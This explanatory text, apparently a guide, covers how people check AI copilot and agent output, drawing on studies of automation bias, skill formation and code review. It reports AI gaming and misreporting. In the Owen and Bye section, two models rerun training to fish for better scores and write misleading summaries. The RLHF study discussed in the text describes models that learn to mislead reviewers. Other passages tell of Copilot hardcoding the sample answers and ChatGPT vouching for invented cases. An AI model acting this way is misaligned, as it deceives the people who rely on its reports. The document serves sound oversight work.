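Agreement between two copilots is less reassuring the more often they fail together. Suppose each copilot makes a particular mistake in calculating a total 20% of the time and is otherwise right. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time and both are right 64% of the time, so a total they agree on has about a 6% chance of being wrong. If the second copilot instead makes the mistake in three-quarters of the cases where the first one does, that chance rises to about 17%, which is hardly better than the 20% for one copilot alone.

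Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, observed 12 blind people who used copilots for spreadsheet work, such as analysing inflation data or formatting a class's marks. Spreadsheets are hard to take in with a screen reader, which reads out one cell at a time. All 12 checked the copilots' work, and nine did so by giving it to a different AI system, especially when the task involved charts or colours. When the two systems agreed, participants were sometimes falsely confident, because both had made the same errors. Fifteen of the 18 errors that the researchers observed were in visual tasks, and participants missed about half of those.

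The participants were cautious. They also inspected cells, sorted and filtered columns, questioned the original copilot and drew on what they already knew about the data. But when part of a chart's content was cut off, they had few ways to check the chart without using another AI system. Sighted reviewers have a similar problem when a copilot writes in code or a language they can't read.

### Asking a second person

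Having another person check the output takes the most time, because it occupies someone else as well as the reviewer. It is also the best way to find mistakes that come from the reviewer's own assumptions. Someone from the warehouse might immediately ask what happens to orders that go out in two parcels. A second sales manager who reads only the finished analysis will probably miss the fault for the same reasons as the first. The second person therefore needs different knowledge from the reviewer's, as well as the original request and the data.

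Experts can also recognise competent work on the wrong thing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results and rejected both, for failures that included poor judgement about what makes research publishable and drifting from the instructions. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers may have been stricter because they had their own answers to the same questions. Having those answers also made them unusually well prepared, whereas most professionals can't call on a reviewer who has already done the job.

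All but one of the participants in Perera and colleagues' study said they would ask a sighted person to check visual work. A sighted person would probably notice a missing chart at a glance, but participants would then depend on someone else being available for work that the copilot was supposed to let them do alone.

### How analysts combine methods

Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways of checking an analysis. In *procedure-oriented* checking, reviewers use the copilot's code and explanation to work out what it did. In *data-oriented* checking, they use the original, intermediate and final tables to judge whether the data make sense. The 22 participants began 41 of their 52 reviews with the procedure. On 31 occasions, participants noticed a possible problem but had not yet confirmed it, and in 17 of these they turned mainly to the data next.

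The two approaches complement each other in the sales example. From the code, a manager learns that the copilot joined orders to parcels, which seems sensible. The joined table lists order 103 twice, which might be harmless if the copilot used the table only to list parcels. The manager needs both the code and the table to see that the copilot added up revenue after the join and so counted order 103 twice.

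A participant with a background in finance and accounting noticed that the number of rows in a merged table did not match a quick mental calculation, and investigated. The analysis turned out to be correct. Joining films to actors, for example, should produce several rows per film. An unexpected row count is therefore a good reason to look further, but it isn't proof of a mistake.

Participants also did not need to know Python, the language of the code. Several translated the steps into SQL or spreadsheet operations they knew, although some who couldn't follow the code were less confident in their conclusions. Participants were probably at their most careful, because they knew their job was to look for errors and had just seen one in the tutorial.

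### Why suspicion is a poor trigger

Outside a study, people first have to decide to check at all. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 and asked them to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check results. Of the 890 who gave valid answers:

- 75% reported checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check.
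- 24% said they check rarely or never.
- 25% mentioned comparing results with other sources, such as search engines and websites.
- 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they know.

The last two figures are probably too low, because they count only people who happened to mention these habits. The sample represents the general public, who often use AI for entertainment or casual questions, so professionals may well check more. But people may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. In the survey of university students, 91.6% endorsed verification, but the interviews showed that this could mean anything from returning to the original source to seeing whether two AI answers agreed.

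Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when something looks suspicious may not check an output whose errors are all hard to spot. Suspicion comes from reading for plausibility, so relying on it misses the same errors. The manager would check a revenue figure of $190,000 but not one of $1,900, so the smaller error could end up in a board presentation.

Relying on suspicion also prevents people from learning how well it works. Suppose ten of a manager's last 100 analyses contained a serious mistake, and three of those ten looked odd. The manager checked the three, found a mistake in each and now trusts the instinct. Nothing will correct that impression unless the other seven cause visible trouble later. Some respondents to the survey said they used to check but stopped as they came to trust the results. Stopping may be justified if they had checked a fair sample, but not if they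 had checked only the answers that seemed strange.

It is better for reviewers to decide what will prompt a check before they see the output. Several respondents check whenever the work is for a client or they are responsible for the result. The manager could similarly decide to spend a minute comparing each revenue total with the accounts, whether or not the total looks right.

### Why the copilot's own word is weak evidence

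Asking a copilot whether its work is correct can fail to reveal mistakes. In 2023, a lawyer in a passenger's lawsuit against the airline Avianca asked ChatGPT about cases it had invented. It responded that they could be found in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases, but a search in either one would have shown that they weren't there.

A copilot's assurance that its work is correct is useful only to the extent that the copilot would answer differently if the work were wrong. Suppose 10% of a copilot's citations are invented, and when asked whether each one is real, it labels 95% of the real ones and 80% of the invented ones as real. A citation labeled as real still has about an 8.6% chance of being invented, down from 10%. These rates are illustrative, and newer copilots that can search a database may do much better. If the copilot does search, the useful evidence is the record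 it finds, which the lawyer can open and read.

The same applies to summaries of finished work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

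The models' write-ups made the results look much better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance, and the logs show they recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that those methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Checking them sentence by sentence would therefore have missed the main problem, and the researchers had to check each result.

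Reviewers can use a copilot's account of its work to decide where to look for mistakes. Gu and colleagues found that participants often noticed errors faster when the copilot stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the copilot wrote that it assumed a column labelled "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. Two participants checked this against the data and saw that it was wrong. The statement helped because they could test it, unlike a general assurance that the analysis was correct.

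The sales manager can use the copilot in the same way. An explanation such as "I matched orders with parcel records to keep only shipped orders, then added up revenue by region" is true but doesn't reveal the fault. If the manager asks for the number of rows before and after each step, the answer should show that five orders went into the join and six rows came out. The manager can then sort the joined table by order number and find order 103 listed twice.

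## Why reviewers miss mistakes

A reviewer can know all seven methods and still miss the wrong revenue total. Most of the reasons are older than generative AI. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described several of them in industrial plants, where computers had taken over much of the work and people stayed to monitor it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge writes that engineers who automate a plant may think of its operator as unreliable, but they still leave the operator the jobs they can't work out how to automate. One of these jobs is to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails. Bainbridge argues that this is often harder than running the plant by hand.

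Reviewers miss mistakes partly because it is hard to stay attentive. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log is a classic way to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Watching a system rather than running it also leaves people with a poorer grasp of the situation. Operators who run a plant by hand build up a picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. This takes time, so some would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching lacks this picture when the system fails and they need it most.

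The operator also needs something to compare the computer's decisions with. A company that installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, and then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is working properly, has set what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task."

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to copilots, which move people from producing work to evaluating it. It cites programmers who compared using GitHub Copilot to proofreading. Others had trouble debugging generated code because, unlike with code they had written themselves, they had no intuition about where the bug might be. When a copilot offered many suggestions at once, programmers skimmed them for familiar keywords and structures.

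Bainbridge's half-hour limit for control-room operators doesn't apply directly to document review. Unlike a running plant, a draft contract doesn't change while someone reviews it, so the reviewer can take a break halfway through. The limit is more relevant to someone supervising an agent in real time. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, participants' attention often moved elsewhere while the agent worked.

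### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The sales manager from the earlier example would show this bias if they saw $1,500 in the accounts and $1,900 in the copilot's analysis, and assumed that the accounts were out of date. Automation bias is one cause of *overreliance*, which means accepting outputs that the user should have rejected or corrected.

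Researchers measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The results vary widely. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of responses from the general public showed automation bias, compared with 3.9% of those from cadets at West Point, the US military academy. In a mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' correct ratings from 82% to 46%, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Managers therefore have no single rate to use in the cost model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

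The safety report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable attitude to AI, or if correcting it took extra effort. When correcting took extra effort, some people may have noticed the mistake and let it stand. A reviewer has a reason to decide that a suggestion is probably fine if fixing it takes much longer than accepting it.

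### When mistakes are rare

Better copilots make fewer mistakes, which gives reviewers less practice at finding them and less reason to expect any. When a company replaces its copilot with a better one, its reviewers may therefore become less careful.

| | Old copilot | New copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flawed outputs | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| Caught | 40 | 5 |
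| Missed | 10 | 5 |

The reviewers have become much worse at catching mistakes, but the number they miss has halved. If the company stopped reviewing outputs, 10 flawed ones would get through with the new copilot, the same number as with the old copilot and careful review.

Someone who reviews 20 outputs a day used to catch a mistake on most days and now catches one every two weeks. It would be hard for them to tell whether this is because the copilot is good or because they have stopped checking carefully.

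The detection rates in this example are invented, but psychologists have good evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the *low-prevalence effect*. In one simulated baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

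One explanation is that people change how much evidence they need before they report a problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in this threshold. Some shift is reasonable when flaws become rarer. Suppose an oddly round number appears in 60% of flawed reports and 5% of good ones. If 5% of all reports are flawed, a report with such a number has a 39% chance of being flawed. If only 1% are flawed, the chance is 11%. A reviewer who used to investigate every round number may sensibly stop, but will then miss the flawed reports that those checks would have caught.

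Reviewers can also miss mistakes because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most of the misses to lapses of this kind. A reviewer whose mind wanders doesn't necessarily finish sooner, so time spent on review is a poor measure of its quality.

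The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to do so with seven changes, including slowing people down and having two people search together. People found more rare targets only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done, and this also produced more false alarms.

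All of these experiments use images, and reading a legal brief is a different task from looking for a knife in a suitcase. Reviewers can check documents in more ways, such as by opening a cited case. The size of the effect in document review is therefore uncertain, though boredom probably affects readers too.

### Fluency read as competence

Copilots write just as smoothly when they are wrong as when they are right. In the Kansas Press Association article, Feigh points to research showing that people find material more credible when it is easy to read.

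Training may strengthen this effect. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings of outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the main model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, this process can reward the main model for producing such answers.

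Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For the first task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. For the second, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test.

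After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training. But the trained model's wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one. That makes sense,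 because the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and reviewers tend to write simple tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious doubts about the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They report that Wen and colleagues' code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered. The model that predicted ratings wasn't given the passage. A model trained under these conditions can only learn to be persuasive, because it has no way to learn which answers are right.

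Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the original pattern didn't return. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information intentionally, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

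Reviewers accepted many more wrong outputs once those outputs were better presented, and the dispute over how the models became persuasive doesn't change that. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that good presentation gets mistakes past a short review, but weak evidence that ordinary training makes copilots misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is.

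### No independent picture of a right answer

A reviewer who doesn't know what a correct result would look like has nothing to compare the output with. People who produce the work themselves learn what a correct result looks like as they work. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read.

For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had 30 minutes with a coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to complete a task the company had used to hire data scientists. They had to build a model that predicts *attrition* (which employees will leave) and present it in a notebook, a document that combines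 code, results and explanation.

The dataset described how employees worked but didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated. Participants therefore had to invent a substitute for the missing label and consider what they could conclude from a model built on it.

Without human help, the agent solved this problem badly. Suppose it labels employees as "leaving" if they work more than 50 hours a week and rarely meet their manager. It then trains a model to predict that label from data that includes working hours and meetings with the manager. The model learns the agent's made-up rule and reaches an accuracy above 90%, even though it has learned nothing about who leaves. This is an example of *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs already contain the answer it is supposed to predict.

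Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of their notebooks contained label leakage that none of those 11 participants noticed. Ma and colleagues also asked participants what their model used, how it defined leaving and whether its reasoning was circular. They classed participants as experts or novices by self-reported data science experience and skill rather than by job title.

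| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Recognised the circularity | 2 people | Nobody |
| Could explain the model's inputs | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Produced a fully executed analysis with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

Expertise helped people understand the work only when they applied it. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding because they had left nearly everything to the agent. One handed the work to three subagents, didn't look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result. The experts who understood their work best explored the data themselves and questioned the agent's choices, so they finished less. The seven participants with the highest understanding completed 30% of the required notebook on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whom the researchers could score. Two designers completed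 the whole notebook without understanding any of it.

Some novices did try to review. One read the agent's responses carefully and carried on even after admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues." Another asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements. The prototype had all the required parts, but asking about the requirements couldn't reveal that the model was circular.

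Participants then reviewed a flawed analysis without AI and showed the same weakness. About 70% noticed that it wrongly excluded people who didn't use the tool under study, an exclusion the text stated openly. But nobody noticed that it interpreted a negative correlation that was practically zero (−0.005). To catch that, they would have had to compare the sentence with the number behind it.

People who trusted AI more before the session were much more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68) and more engaged and satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. If a team leader asks colleagues how sure they are of their AI-assisted work, the answers may therefore reflect their trust in AI more than the quality of the work.

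Ma and colleagues present these results as hypotheses, and the sample is too small for anything firmer. If two of 20 people spot a problem and expertise makes no difference, both will be among the eight experts by chance about 15% of the time. The participants came from one company and did one task with one agent. They also had a time limit, whereas the original hiring task allowed several days, so some of those who missed the leakage might have found it with more time. Still, the circular model came with an impressive accuracy figure, and people are glad to accept results like that.

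*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, found a similar link between confidence and scrutiny in 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. Workers with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants also described their critical thinking as shifting from producing material to verifying information, fitting responses into their work and overseeing the task.

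Lee and colleagues relied on self-reports, so they measured perceived effort, not how often people caught mistakes. Less thought isn't always a mistake, since someone who correctly trusts a copilot to fix commas has no reason to think hard about them. The survey can't show that confidence causes the lack of scrutiny, because people may feel confident only because they have never looked closely enough to find a problem.

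### Time pressure

Most of these problems get worse when people are in a hurry. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said of rushed work, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done." Another felt unable to stop using AI because colleagues who used it would get ahead.

Participants often chose to check less because the stakes were low or the task didn't interest them. That can be sensible, as the cost model shows. Others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One said that an AI citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it." Reviewers whose copilot rarely makes such obvious mistakes may not get that reminder.

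An experiment with pathology experts gives a more precise picture. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. Across 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times. They abandoned right judgements in about 7% of assessments whether or not they were rushed, but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure. (The researchers had to discard some data and could only describe this difference, not test it statistically.)

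This suggests that extra time doesn't automatically make people more independent of the AI.

### How reviewing skill fails to develop

Bainbridge also worried that future operators would lack the skills of the first people to supervise automated plants, who had once run them by hand. She wrote that these early supervisors were "riding on their skills." Skills deteriorate without use, and the knowledge needed to handle unusual situations develops only through practice and feedback.

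Copilots raise the same concern. A senior accountant who spots a suspicious total has probably calculated thousands of totals, and a trainee who has only approved them may not learn to notice when one looks wrong.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the first hour of this process. In a trial run through an Anthropic research programme, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

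According to Anthropic, developers with AI averaged 50% on a test, and developers without it averaged 67%. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which measure the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think errors explain much of the difference in scores, because developers without AI ran into more of them (a median of three, compared with one) and had to work out the causes.

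Results within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
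| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who kept asking the AI to find their errors scored lowest, even though they were busy throughout, which suggests that being active is different from learning. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those with the best scores may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Shen and Tamkin measured learning after about an hour, whereas professional skills develop over years.

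Other studies suggest something similar. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of letting AI replace practice tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the teams for two elite international contests. The researchers suggest that this exception arises because such contests select people who use AI alongside practice, not because talented people can skip practice.

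Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 diary entries by 207 Swedish software engineering students. Many turned to AI because they didn't understand something, and for the same reason they couldn't tell when its answer was wrong. Relying on it then gave them fewer chances to learn, so the problem reinforced itself. Telling such students to verify the output doesn't help much because verification is, in Ahmad's words, "a competence, not merely a behavior." Some students avoided this problem by rewriting generated code until they understood it before adding it to the project.

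There is much less evidence about whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives one reason such questions are hard to settle. Companies have records of millions of interactions with AI, but these don't measure learning, and the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants. Claims about the long-term effect on reviewers are therefore still mostly forecasts, though worrying ones for professions that train people through routine work.

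### Do better models and skilled reviewers solve the problem?

One could argue that none of this matters much if copilots keep improving. The earlier table supports this, since the better copilot halved the number of missed mistakes even though its reviewers were worse. Real results can also be good overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its review of the research that, for several kinds of diagnosis, clinicians with AI do better on average than clinicians without it.

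But the total harm also depends on how much work people give the copilot and how serious the remaining mistakes are. In the table, the better copilot's advantage disappears if the company responds by producing twice as many outputs, or if the average missed mistake does twice as much harm. Both are plausible, because people give more important work to tools they trust, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be the hardest to see. In the Faros AI data on software developers, bugs and incidents grew faster than output, although those figures can't show that AI was the cause.

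Better models probably reduce harm when the work stays the same, but they are less reassuring when a company uses each improvement to delegate riskier work.

Skilled, engaged people sometimes review well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds mixed results overall, but cites cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the only two people to recognise the circular attrition model were data scientists. However, the cadets' training didn't seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice, and rejecting good outputs also wastes time.

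Staying engaged is the harder part. Ma and colleagues compared how involved participants said they would be with how involved they actually were. Seven of the 12 novices overestimated their involvement and none underestimated it. Experts judged their involvement more accurately on average, but it still depended on the situation. One expert data scientist worked closely through the unfamiliar attrition data and questioned the agent's choices, but said that in his daily work he and his colleagues no longer look at the code or its outputs and just read the summaries.

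## Reviewing AI-written code

Software teams had a routine for reviewing each other's work long before copilots. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, someone proposes changes to a project by opening a *pull request*, which others can review before the changes are merged. Reviewers read the *diff*, which shows every line added or removed. Software usually also runs the project's automated tests and shows whether they pass.

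Agents now open pull requests too, and Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that this removes a safeguard. People have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it by hand, but an agent's change can pass its tests without anyone understanding it. Reviewers can then approve the change because they mistakenly believe they understand it.

A good review therefore includes steps that a reviewer can't complete without understanding the change. The order below is based on judgement, not experiments, and starts with quick steps that may make the later ones unnecessary.

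### State the intended behaviour and check the scope

Suppose an online shop lets customers ask for a refund up to 14 days after delivery. A developer asks an agent to "add refund requests with a 14-day limit", and the agent opens a pull request with this Python code:

```python
def refund_allowed(order, today):
    return (today - order.placed_on).days <= 14

def request_refund(order_id, today):
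    try:
        order = load_order(order_id)
        if refund_allowed(order, today):
            send_refund(order)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "We have received your request."
```

The first function checks whether an order is recent enough. The second looks up the order, pays the refund if the first function allows it, and shows the customer a message.

Before opening the diff, the reviewer should write down what the change is supposed to do, with an example: "A customer whose order arrives on 9 March can ask for a refund until 23 March." The description should come from the shop's terms or from whoever wanted the feature. A reviewer who reads the code first may describe what it does and then agree with it.

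Checking the code against the prompt isn't enough either. The developer asked for a 14-day limit without saying when the 14 days begin, so the code matches the prompt even though the agent counted from the order date instead of the delivery date.

A reviewer can ask a colleague why they made a particular choice in their code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed blog posts and Reddit threads about code review in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, and found that developers often complain that they can't do this with an AI agent. One developer described the extra work as "reconstructing intent."

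Next, the reviewer compares the list of changed files with what the feature needs. Suppose the agent has also upgraded the library that handles card payments. The upgrade may be harmless, but nobody asked for it and it could affect every payment in the shop, so it belongs in a separate pull request. The reviewer should also look for missing changes, such as an update to the help page about refunds. If the diff is too long to read properly, the reviewer should send it back at this point and ask for smaller pieces.

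### Read the tests before trusting them

The agent has also written two tests, and both pass:

```python
def test_request_inside_limit():
    order = Order(placed_on=date(2026, 3, 1))
    assert refund_allowed(order, today=date(2026, 3, 10))

def test_request_outside_limit():
    order = Order(placed_on=date(2026, 3, 1))
    assert not refund_allowed(order, today=date(2026, 3, 20))
```

The two tests pass because they contain the same wrong assumption as the code. The agent wrote the code and the tests from one reading of the request, so the tests also count from the order date. Neither test includes a delivery date, so neither can reveal the mistake.

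The second test even makes the mistake harder to fix. If the order arrived on 9 March, a customer who asks for a refund on 20 March is only 11 days into the refund period and should get the money. But a developer who corrects the function and adds that delivery date to the test will see the test fail, and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

Reviewers should therefore ask where the expected answers in a test came from. Here they came from the code's own rule, not from the shop's terms. It also helps to break the code on purpose and see whether the tests fail. If the reviewer changes the limit from 14 days to anything from 9 to 18 days, both tests still pass, so they barely test the limit.

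If an agent's code passes tests that the agent also wrote, that is only weak evidence that the code is correct, just as agreement between two copilots is weak evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Tests that someone writes from the shop's terms are more likely to catch a misreading of those terms.

Code can also pass tests without solving the problem. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), participants received a program that was supposed to find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers. Copilot had instead written conditions that returned the answers to the sample cases. Several participants were baffled because they couldn't imagine a person writing it that way.

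### Run the change

The reviewer now tries the example they wrote at the start, using a test copy of the shop that can't move real money. They ask for a refund on 20 March for an order placed on 1 March and delivered on 9 March. The screen shows "We have received your request."

The message looks like success, but it appears whether or not the shop pays the refund. The reviewer has to open the payment records to see that no refund went out. Running a change is useful only if the reviewer knows what should happen and checks where it would happen.

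The reviewer should also try things that real customers do, such as clicking the button twice. The new code doesn't mark an order as refunded, so a customer who clicks twice could get the money twice unless `send_refund` itself prevents duplicate refunds.

### Inspect error handling, security and duplication

Some faults rarely show up in a normal run, so the reviewer has to look for them in the code.

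To check error handling, the reviewer asks what happens when each operation fails and who finds out. In this code, `except Exception: pass` discards every error. If the payment service is down, the customer sees the usual message but gets no money, and the shop has no record of the problem.

To check security, the reviewer asks who controls each input. The order number comes from the customer's browser, and the code never checks that the order belongs to the logged-in user. Anyone who guesses a number could trigger a refund on a stranger's order. The tests can't catch this because they only cover dates. One developer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues wrote that login code "looks correct" to anyone who isn't "specifically thinking adversarially".

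The reviewer finds duplication by searching the project for code that already does the same job. The shop already has a function called `return_deadline`, which counts from delivery, and uses it to print the last day for refunds in its delivery emails. If the shop merged the agent's version, customers would see an earlier deadline on the website than in the email. The search also gives the reviewer another chance to notice the wrong date. Repetition was also a common complaint in Tang and colleagues' study, where one participant said Copilot had put out "the exact same code over and over again for every button".

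### Decide

The reviewer can approve the pull request, ask for changes or close it. Asking for changes makes sense here because the faults are specific and easy for the agent or a person to fix. The date check can become `today <= return_deadline(order)`, which corrects the rule and removes the duplication. The new code also needs a check on who owns the order, protection against double refunds, a visible error when payment fails, and tests that include delivery dates. If the whole approach had been wrong, closing the pull request might have been quicker.

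Before approving a change, reviewers can test their understanding by explaining it without looking at the code. For example, they might explain what happens to an order that arrives three weeks late (with the agent's code, the customer can never get a refund). Spinellis recommends this kind of caution because of the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how something works much better than they do. Psychologists first demonstrated it by asking students to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

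A pull request that only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment doesn't need all of these steps. The harm a missed mistake could do is a better guide to how much review a change needs than the length of the diff. The refund code is only a dozen lines long, but it needs careful review because it pays out money.

### How programmers reviewed inline suggestions

Early studies of copilots looked at much smaller outputs. *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) observed 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested the next line or block of code. Programmers who already knew what they wanted to write reviewed suggestions by "pattern matching". They glanced at a suggestion to see whether it had the function names or the loop they expected, then accepted or dismissed it. One dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

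Programmers who were unsure how to proceed were more careful. They read the code line by line, ran it, looked up documentation or relied on a type checker, which finds certain errors without running the program. One participant never ran the code because the type checker seemed sufficient. A type checker would find nothing wrong with the refund rule, since the order date and the delivery date are both valid dates.

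Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions, which included 1,096 suggestions, and label what they had been doing. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and planned to check it later, because accepted code appears in colour, which makes it easier to read, and because several one-line suggestions may make sense only as a block.

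Programmers often kept reviewing Copilot's suggestions after accepting them. Mozannar and colleagues found that the labels nearly doubled their estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with Copilot, compared with existing measures. According to Tang and colleagues' summary of the results, programmers spent 38% of their time verifying suggestions, testing and debugging, and editing code.

Programmers could review short suggestions reasonably well by pattern matching because they already had the right line in mind. Someone reviewing an agent's pull request usually has no such expectation, but can form one by writing down the intended behaviour first.

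### What eye-tracking adds

People aren't always good at describing how they review code, so some researchers record where reviewers look. Tang and colleagues did this with 28 participants, mostly students, who had to find and fix 12 bugs in code that Copilot had generated for three small Java projects. The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code.

| | Told | Not told |
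|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Average time with eyes resting on the material, per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |

Participants who were told that AI had written the code fixed more bugs and reported more effort than those who weren't. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised. This suggests that labelling AI-written code helps people review it, but the groups were small and the difference in bugs fixed only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Even the participants who were told left more than 40% of the bugs in place, although they had only 20 minutes per project.

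Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, more carefully isolated the effect of labelling code as AI-generated. They showed 32 practitioners from 20 organisations four Python files based on code people wrote before ChatGPT and Copilot came out. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included a made-up prompt. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

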